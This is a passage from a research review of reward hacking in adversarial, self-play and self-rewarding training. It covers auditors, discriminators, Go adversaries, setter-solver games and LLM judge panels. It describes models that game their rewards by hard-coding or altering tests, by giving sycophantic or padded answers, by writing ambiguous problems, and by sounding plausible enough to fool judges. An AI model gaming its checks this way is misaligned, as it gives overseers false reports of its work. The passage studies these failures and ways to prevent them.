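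In the later stage, the auditor protects the training of an ordinary player. If R is the reward model's score and A the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, the player receives

R × A^γ

where γ sets the severity. On a test set in which genuine responses and exploits had almost equal scores from the reward model, the auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a genuine response with that average would keep 79 percent of its reward and an exploit 4 percent. Raising γ too far reduces exploitation further but penalises good responses as well, so the player loses reward through false rejections.

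Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias means padding responses because the reward model favours long ones. Code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding their outputs or altering them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models they used:

| | Before reinforcement learning | No protection | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | Auditor |
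|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden code tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced all three exploits the most, without making the code worse. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses also helped, but less. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to continuous monitoring, arguing that a player can eventually find a way around a reward model that has been repaired once. But the auditor is also frozen while the player trains, so the same objection applies. The auditor's access to the activations may explain more, since the activations can distinguish genuine responses from exploits when the final score doesn't. The researchers consider freezing safe because the hacker tried harder to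 evade the auditor than an ordinary player would. But the hacker and the ordinary player start from the same model, so the results don't show what a stronger player could do.

Exploits also spread between tasks. Training a hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Detection spread less easily, though auditors trained on sycophancy recognised padding fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Between code gaming and the other two exploits, AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor can therefore miss kinds of exploit it didn't train on, even though a player may learn them indirectly.

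### A discriminator for live music

A discriminator can supplement a reward model when there are plenty of good human examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to play chords under a melody as a musician improvises it, without knowing the next notes. The model's coherence reward comes from networks trained to identify which melodies and chords belong together. The model exploited this reward by repeating simple chords that fitted the melody. One musician complained that an earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". A rule already penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model could avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords.

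Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and estimates the probability D that they come from a collection of human-written songs. The player's reward now includes −log(1 − D), along with the coherence reward and the rule penalties. Repetitive chords get a low D, while realistic chords that ignore the melody get a low coherence reward. As in a GAN, the discriminator's training labels record whether the chords came from the human-written songs or the player, so nobody has to identify exploits.

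To keep the discriminator from overpowering the player, the program limits how often the discriminator is updated. For the first 200 steps, the program updates it once for every five updates to the player. After that, the program updates it only if the player's realism reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three steps, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. In the main run, the discriminator was updated just 27 times in the remaining 800 steps.

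The researchers measured harmony as the share of the time that the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity as the effective number of distinct chord patterns. On melodies from the test set, they found:

| Source of the chords | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
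| Human-written songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Diversity rose more, from 5.7 to 12.9, when the model played with another model that improvised the melody. However, the diversity measure uses a network from the coherence reward, so it isn't fully independent of what the player trained on.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. On average, they rated the one with the discriminator highest for harmony, adaptation speed and their sense of control. Its lead over the earlier reinforcement-learning system was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. The earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the ratings support the new system as a whole more than the discriminator in particular.

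Exploitation returned when Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, even though the discriminator was still learning. The player began to produce malformed sequences, such as chords without a proper beginning. Restoring the penalty for invalid sequences alone made it produce valid chords again. Exploitation may have returned because the rewards are added together, so a gain in coherence can offset a loss in realism. The auditor prevents this by multiplying the score by a probability, so a probability near zero cancels even a very high score.

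### When the labels show only who wrote something

In language tasks, a judge trained on labels based on who wrote the text can learn to recognise style instead of quality. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell experts' answers from the player's and rewards the player when the critic mistakes its answer for an expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that simply splitting examples this way encourages the critic to judge style. It therefore counts the player's reasoning as good if that reasoning reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that both the good and bad examples include each style.

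*CoRe* (2026) solves a similar problem for video by adding poor real clips, such as ones with unsteady motion, and training the reward model to rank them below good real clips. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) retrains its reward model whenever generated pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, which it treats as a sign of reward hacking. A generator that had surpassed the references would also trigger this retraining, which could then hold it back.

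A judge can also adapt by changing its rubric, the list of criteria it applies. DR Tulu, a system described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), keeps adding rules against exploits as they appear during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a model to write new criteria as the player improves, because a fixed list stops distinguishing good responses once most of them satisfy it. But something still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a criterion that the response probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses a frozen judge to train its rubric writer. A player that can no longer exploit the rubric may still exploit the validator or judge.

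### Can retraining keep up with a stronger player?

A capable player might find new exploits faster than the judge learns to reject old ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the two might settle into an equilibrium in which the exploit persists but is better hidden.

Kirchner and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, because they varied the verifier's size. The game worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers caution that better settings might have made both extremes work. When they rewarded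 the prover only for its verifier score, as in ordinary RLHF, its accuracy still eventually collapsed in many rounds, but generally later in each successive round.

These results suggest that retraining can help a judge keep up with a considerably more capable player, as long as the labels are right. Correct labels were easy to get in these experiments because Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, and Wolf and colleagues labelled responses with a model 17 times the size of the player. Even penalising exploits one by one requires a way to detect them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that such penalties cut reward hacking from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems, but every remedy it tested relied on some access to the true reward or on information about whether the model had cheated.

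When people supply the labels, the player may learn to fool them too. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. The study had design flaws, but the risk is plausible because the prover was being trained to make its errors harder to spot. If those contractors had been labelling the data, the verifier would then have been trained on their mistakes.

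## Self-play under fixed rules

Players can exploit a rule book or simulator by using its rules or physics in ways the designers didn't intend, though they can't mislead it as they can a judge.

### Hide-and-seek

In the experiments of Baker and colleagues, each game of hide-and-seek lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent, which gave the hiders time to rearrange boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Neither team earned anything for touching objects, but each learned to use them in response to what the other had just learned:

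| Games played so far | Team | New strategy | Problem it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from locked boxes | Seekers chased them in the open |
| 100 million | Seekers | Climb over the walls with a ramp | Shelters kept them out |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | Seekers climbed in |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | No ramp stood near the shelter |
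| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building | Seekers rode in on boxes |

Riding a box, which the researchers call box surfing, was the only one of these strategies that relied on a quirk of the simulator. A player moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the player wasn't touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore move itself and the box together. The seekers learned this only after the hiders had begun locking the ramps away, a stage the researchers had expected to be the last. The hiders responded by locking the boxes, with only partial success. Their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

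Both teams found other exploits. OpenAI's researchers write in *emergent tool use*, a post about the project, that players quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists several from this one. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air. Hiders used a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving that area, hiders also took a box and kept running. These tricks countered obvious threats: walls for the seekers, and ramps and pursuit for the hiders.

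The rules can also give one team more opportunity to find exploits. In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Only the hiders could have found this trick, because only they could move at that stage.

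Penalising hiders for going near the walls made the trick harder to learn but didn't stop them from learning it, because the rules still rewarded it. They learned it after about 35 billion samples of play with no penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the seekers were free to move, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In the last case, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

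### Two ways to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained two very different adversaries against KataGo. The earlier one got KataGo to pass too soon, then won under the scoring rules because of a few stray stones. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

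The later adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo misjudged which stones were safe, and it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 2,200 chip-days, over 100 times as many as the early one. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million.

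If human players scored the final positions, KataGo would win the game with the stray stones but still lose the one with the captured ring, so only the early adversary exploits the referee. KataGo is also partly responsible for the loss with the stray stones, because the researchers had switched off its optional features for more human-like play and it had trained under similar scoring rules. Its developer estimated that between a few percent and 20 percent of its training games used such rules, which may explain why it handled them badly.

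The difference also affected how easy the weaknesses were to fix. Wang and colleagues stopped the early adversary with a few lines of code that forbade KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves elsewhere. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The patched KataGo had to move in these standoffs, and another adversary learned to set them up. That adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo.

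No such patch exists for the ring. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94 percent of games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after another 1,155 chip-days of training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same KataGo network when that network used 4,096 search steps.

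Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. In every case, newly trained adversaries found a way to win:

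| Defence | How the new adversary won | Its win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on set positions, to December 2023 | Tricked KataGo into giving up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on set positions, to May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Captured a ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, then an adversary trained separately | Captured a long ring | 81% | 512 |
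| Vision transformer | Captured a ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

These attacks took fairly little computing power. The adversary that exploited the gift of two stones used 6 percent as much as its victim, and the one trained separately against the nine-round defender used less than 5 percent. But the defences did make attacks harder. That last adversary's win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender used 4,096 search steps.

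People can use the trap too. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert player, learned it from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one where the bot started with nine extra stones. The weakness may still be common. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He was describing a trick that people had learned from weak programs built to beat strong ones, but his remark doesn't show whether any particular defence works.

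### Past versions, leagues and populations

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of thinking gives a player little reason to explore. Researchers can widen the range of opponents in several ways.

The simplest way to stop a player from cycling through the same strategies is to keep its old versions as opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains only against its latest self may learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors, and repeat this cycle forever. In fictitious self-play, it plays against opponents drawn at random from all its earlier versions. Once those versions play rock, paper and scissors equally often, no single choice beats the mixture on average, so the player gains nothing by switching.

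Drawing every old version equally often wastes games on opponents the player already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play favours the difficult ones. For example, each opponent's weight might be (1 − w)², where w is the player's win rate against it. If the win rates against three old versions are 90, 50 and 20 percent, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the player meets them in 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. This helps the player remember how to beat old strategies, but not how to beat a strategy that no earlier version has used. Old versions of KataGo, for instance, probably wouldn't have set the ring trap.

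A league adds players to self-play that train to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three kinds of player. Main agents, which the designers want to make strong, play themselves and all earlier members of the league. Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents. League exploiters train against every earlier member, so they can find weaknesses that the whole league shares. When an exploiter succeeds, its strategy joins the league and the main agents learn to counter it.

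The nine-round defence in Go resembles a small league with one exploiter at a time. Its final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but it didn't learn in general that rings are dangerous. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think a league with many more exploiters might eventually cover every form of the trap, but they would need a way to find attacks with less computing power.

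Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose opponents more systematically. The program starts with a few strategies, plays them all against one another and records the results in a table. It then calculates the table's equilibrium, meaning how often each side should use each strategy if no others existed. It trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the table and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with only rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then one third of each, no new strategy can beat it, and the process stops. In a game as large as Go, training is imperfect, so the process may stop while the mixture still has a weakness that training failed to find.

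Opponents need to be useful as well as different. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares its method with one that favours new strategies unlike the old ones. With equal computing budgets, the population chosen for variety was easier to exploit. Strong play doesn't require a population, either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a player for an online strategy game only against the current version of itself. But KataGo shows that a superhuman player can still have serious weaknesses.

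None of these methods fixes a faulty rule, because they all train players for the game as the designers programmed it. If the simulator lets seekers ride boxes, riding boxes is a legitimate strategy in that game, and a good exploiter will find it sooner. More opponents can teach hiders to lock the boxes, but the hiders then spend their time guarding against a flaw in the simulator. KataGo could learn from the early adversary to capture every stray stone before passing. It would stop losing under the computer's scoring rules, but human players would find many of its moves pointless. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MAESTRO that varies the environment together with the opponent. Even MAESTRO would leave box surfing possible if every environment used the same physics. Only a change to the rules removes the exploit, and the change can introduce another, as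 the ban on passing showed.

### Word games

Language models can also train by self-play when a program can settle who won. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get a defender to say it unawares. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it. The program only has to check which words each player used. If neither player wins within the allowed number of turns, the game is a draw.

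One model plays both roles. It first imitates games played by GPT-4, a stronger model, and then trains on the winning side of its own games. After three rounds of self-play, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.6 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The same model averaged 51.2 after imitation and ordinary instruction training without self-play, a small difference of 1.4 points.

The rules still allow tricks that require little reasoning. An attacker could ask the defender to recite a long list of common words, or a defender could avoid losing by saying almost nothing. The designers reduce this risk by keeping ordinary instruction data in the training, which discourages the model from drifting too far from normal conversation.

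### Models that set their own problems

In another kind of self-play, a setter writes problems and a solver answers them. The two are often copies of the same model. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system for coding puzzles, a program runs the code to check the answers. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the setter for problems of suitable difficulty.

*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula for the setter's reward. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the setter receives 1 − s, but only if some attempts succeed and some fail. A problem that is too easy or impossible earns nothing. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with a probability p of success. The setter's average reward is then

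(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. (This calculation is original.) The setter therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. A hard but fair problem can have that success rate, but so can an ambiguous one with four plausible readings, only one of which matches the stored answer. The formula can't tell them apart, and the solver learns little from guessing which reading the setter had in mind.

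*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that self-play games with fixed rules have a basic problem, because a sufficiently capable setter has several strategies that maximise its reward while teaching the solver nothing useful. Some of these strategies require a setter that can do as much as the paper's own, which works on real software. Another, the "tunnel-vision" strategy, could also arise in Absolute Zero. The paper recommends tying the problems closely to real material and limiting how long self-play continues.

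The clearest evidence that setters do this in practice comes from R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematics. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the setter most when half of the solver's attempts match that answer. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to check samples of R-Zero's problems. The share that made sense fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

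R-Zero's difficulty filter made this worse. It keeps only problems on which between 30 and 80 percent of the solver's answers agree, and in the fifth round 27.6 percent of the problems it kept were valid. That would be expected if contradictory or incomplete problems split the solver's answers. To test whether such problems do harm, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a solver on 1,273 problems. One copy received 507 invalid problems, and the other received repaired versions of them. The repairs raised the final average on seven mathematics tests from 46.5 to 49.9.

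R-Zero penalises problems that share too much wording, but its setter also kept producing the same few types with different wording or numbers. Three types made up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round. The wording check split the most common type into 22 groups, and because the penalty grows with the size of a group, the setter largely avoided the penalty. *G-Zero* (2026) uses the same kind of check, along with a length penalty to stop its setter from earning reward through verbosity.

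Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, trains the solver to recognise flawed problems before self-play begins. The setter loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses call a problem invalid. The solver also loses reward for rejecting a valid problem, which discourages it from rejecting everything. A frozen model then compares each new problem with eight others from the same batch and cancels the reward for that problem if any of the eight is of the same type. A problem has about a 43 percent chance of passing when 10 percent of the batch is of its type, but only a 6 percent chance when 30 percent is.

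After ten rounds, R-Zero's solver scored 11.6 points below its starting model, while R-Quest's scored 5.8 points above it. R-Quest's improvement depended on a stronger model, which had labelled the valid and invalid problems that the solver first learned from. R-Quest's setter might still learn to write problems whose flaws the solver doesn't recognise, but this had not visibly hurt the solver by the tenth round, when its scores were highest.

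Where a program can check a problem, the test for validity can be stricter. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) multiplies the setter's scores for validity, correctness and usefulness, so an invalid problem earns nothing. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) requires each software bug the setter creates to break a previously passing test. Tests don't help much if the setter writes them and can get them wrong. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the setter of coding problems earns reward when the solver passes some tests but not all, so a single wrong test could earn the setter that reward even when the solver's code is correct.

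*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) has the solver write programs in Rust and prove that they do what the problem asks. The proof checker makes it very hard for the solver to cheat, but it doesn't test whether the problem was worth solving. The researchers found that self-play worked well only when the setter took difficulty and variety into account.

Most of the evidence so far points to the setter as the player that games the reward. The setter chooses the problems, and a reward for difficulty gives it credit for anything that makes the solver fail often enough. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) avoids this incentive by not training the setter. But its solver, like R-Zero's, learns from its own answers, so it earns reward for repeating any mistake it makes in most of its attempts.

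## Language models rewarded by their own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, a language model answers questions and then judges its own answers, with no opponent. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because human feedback might limit how good a model can become. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B was better at both following instructions and judging responses. The method is a useful baseline for debate because it has no critic that could gain from false rejections.

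*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding models did poorly on mathematics, and Zhou's experiment suggests one reason.

### A higher pass rate without better answers

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 128 problems four times each. The same model then judged each answer, scoring it from 0 to 1, and answers that scored 0.5 or more were accepted. The training program paired accepted and rejected answers to the same problem and made the model more likely to write the accepted ones. Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other problems, using an answer key hidden from the judge.

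The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. By the end, the judge was only 6 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, despite instructions in its prompt to grade strictly and solve each problem independently.

Accuracy was low because the player had to reply with only a final answer and a short explanation, with its usual reasoning switched off. This also left it little room to earn more reward by answering correctly. As a control, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, and the pass rate was not inflated. The inflation therefore came from basing rewards on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method itself.

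The result was less consistent when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model judged itself. In three of five runs, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and its answers grew longer. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise.

Selection alone can have the same effect. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then choose the one it rated highest. Compared with taking one at random, this raised the share of programs that worked only slightly, from 27 to 29 percent. The gap between the share the model judged correct and the share that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

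Zhou worked alone, with models of at most 14 billion parameters, and most runs lasted only two rounds. But other teams have seen the same divergence, including Kenton and colleagues when they trained a proposer without a critic. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports it in agents that learn to operate a computer, where a program checked whether they had completed each task. The size of the divergence varied greatly with the choice of judge. With one judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and true success by 5.1. With another, they rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points.

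### How large the gap can get

Under Zhou's bound, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed one minus accuracy. If 20 percent of answers are correct, the judge can accept at most the other 80 percent by mistake. In Zhou's main run, the gap was 74 percentage points.

These are the gaps that Zhou found in other settings, with figures for the Qwen models from a slightly easier sample of 128 problems:

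| Player | Final accuracy | Largest possible gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 16% | 84 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 30% | 70 points | 61 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33% | 67 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 39% | 61 points | 53 points |
| Gemma 3, three exploited runs | 23–25% | 75–77 points | 56–63 points |
| Gemma 3, two other runs | 23–24% | 76–77 points | 37–40 points |
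| Best of 16 programs | 29% | 71 points | 59 points |

No measured gap could violate the bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. Its useful prediction is that exploitation should be worst where the player is usually wrong. The table only modestly supports this. Accuracy doubled between the smallest Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter one, but the gap barely changed. The two groups of Gemma runs had almost the same accuracy and very different gaps, so the bound can't predict whether a particular run will develop a large gap.

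It does show how much the experiment depended on suppressing the player's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 93 percent of these problems when it can reason first, which would limit the gap to 7 points. Zhou's setting is therefore a better guide to problems at the edge of a model's ability than to grade-school mathematics. On 30 competition problems, another model that picked the best of its own 16 answers still had a gap of 35 points, although about a third of its outputs had no readable final answer.

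Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide better evidence that difficulty matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they first fine-tuned a small model to use occasional tricks, such as replying with only a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", and then trained it against separate judges that had the correct answer for reference. Exploitation appeared in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on problems it solved five to seven times.

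Their training method explains part of this. As in Wells and colleagues' experiment, it subtracts the average reward of eight attempts from each reward, and it then divides the difference by the spread. If a trick is the only one of the eight attempts that the judge accepts, its adjusted reward is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five others, the trick's adjusted reward is only about 0.5. The bound does not account for this effect, which makes exploits easier to learn on hard problems as well as more rewarding.

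Lyu and colleagues could also predict which trick the model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model used each trick before training by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 exploited runs, while the trick the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. The sum of these products over every kind of wrong answer is f(1 − a), which Zhou used to rank settings by risk. Without the fine-tuning, the model used such tricks too rarely to learn them within 300 training steps. Zhou's player did not need fine-tuning, because from the start most of its answers were wrong and the judge accepted many of them.

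### Why more judges did not help

Switching to another judge may not prevent the exploitation. Zhou had Llama and Gemma models judge the answers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen player, without training the player against them. As the player learned to satisfy its own judge, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48 to 57 percent for the Llama judge and from 76 to 92 percent for the Gemma judge. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers.

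A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges whose verdict had to be unanimous still accepted 55 percent of wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65 percent over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41 to 73 percent, and accuracy did not change. The false acceptance rate of the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not used in that training, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

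According to Zhou, this happens because the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, a player that learns to sound plausible raises every judge's error rate at once. Suppose three judges vote independently on a wrong answer. If each accepts it with probability 0.6, all three accept it 22 percent of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 73 percent, and at 0.99 to 97 percent. A majority vote would accept it even more often, since it needs only two judges to accept.

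A shared signal also makes judges err on the same answers. In a hypothetical example, three judges each accept half of the wrong answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, and the halves are the same for all three. Each judge accepts 60 percent of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 22 percent of them, but here all three accept 38 percent, the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³.

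In Zhou's main experiment, the panel failed mainly because training had made each judge so unreliable, and less because the judges' mistakes overlapped. The judges unanimously accepted 55 percent of wrong answers. If their individual error rates had been the same but their mistakes unrelated, they would still have unanimously accepted 47 percent.

Judges' errors overlap even when no player is trying to exploit them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)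 found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer, so choosing more accurate judges won't necessarily make a panel more independent.

Using a judge from another model family can still help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers. Final answers improved most when a model from another family checked them, and least when the solver checked its own. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. But these solvers weren't being trained to satisfy the checkers. When Zhou trained a Qwen player against a Llama judge, a gap of about 40 points remained.

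### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge commit to its own written answer before using the player's, which it may accept only if the two match. The player's answer can stay in view while the judge writes.

Zhou compared having the judge commit to its own answer first with telling it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain. On 128 problems, the recomputing judge accepted 71.9 percent of the player's wrong answers. The judge that committed first accepted 1.2 percent, or about one wrong answer in the sample, and its own answer was correct 97 percent of the time. A Llama judge that committed first accepted 3.5 percent.

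A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate should therefore be no higher than its own error rate, here about 7 percent, unless it does worse on the problems that the player gets wrong. Zhou concludes that the recomputing judge was being led by the answer it was judging. But the remedy both makes the judge commit to its own answer and replaces a general score with a matching rule, so it isn't clear how much each change contributes.

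*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains an earlier version of the idea. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect mathematics answer in 14 of 20 tests. When told to solve the problem before grading, it accepted the incorrect answer in six tests, often because it repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When it wrote its own answer separately and then used it as a reference, it accepted the incorrect answer in three.

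Zhou also based the training reward on a stricter version, in which the judge solves each problem without seeing the player's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy therefore prevented exploitation, but the player's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

The judge has to be able to solve the task for committing first to help. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had a large advantage because the player's reasoning was switched off and the judge could solve most of the problems the player got wrong. If both could reason, the judge might share more of the player's mistakes.

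Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python functions, and a search program repeatedly kept the two with the best scores as models for the next eight. Half of each score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Further tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the functions really worked. Each task had two runs of 96 functions, and the table counts those that scored well but failed the hidden tests:

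| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The judge's own solution to the second task accepted badly written durations, so functions were rewarded for making the same error. In one run, the functions became exactly as accurate as the judge's solution. The success on intervals may have depended partly on luck, since Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it all three times, and only four of 96 functions fooled it when it served as an ordinary judge. The deciding factor is therefore the judge's ability to do the particular task, which designers can easily test beforehand.

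The study covers only four tasks, two of which were too easy to show any exploitation. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses such judges. The study found that none of 24 relevant default judge setups in popular evaluation software used the remedy. Nine of them had the judge work through the problem with the player's answer already in view, much like the method that failed in Zhou's test.

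The remedy also needs answers that can be matched. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference answer helped judges on questions with one correct answer but hurt them on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. Showing the judge the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were valid), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that improvement. If a judge's own summary has a similar effect, committing to one first could make the judge reject good summaries because they differ from its own.

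### Rewards for agreement

R-Zero's reward for matching the most common answer also requires no answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward on mathematics problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 answers per problem. On two sets of problems, the model at its peak did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On a third set, of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while its reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed that its answers would agree.

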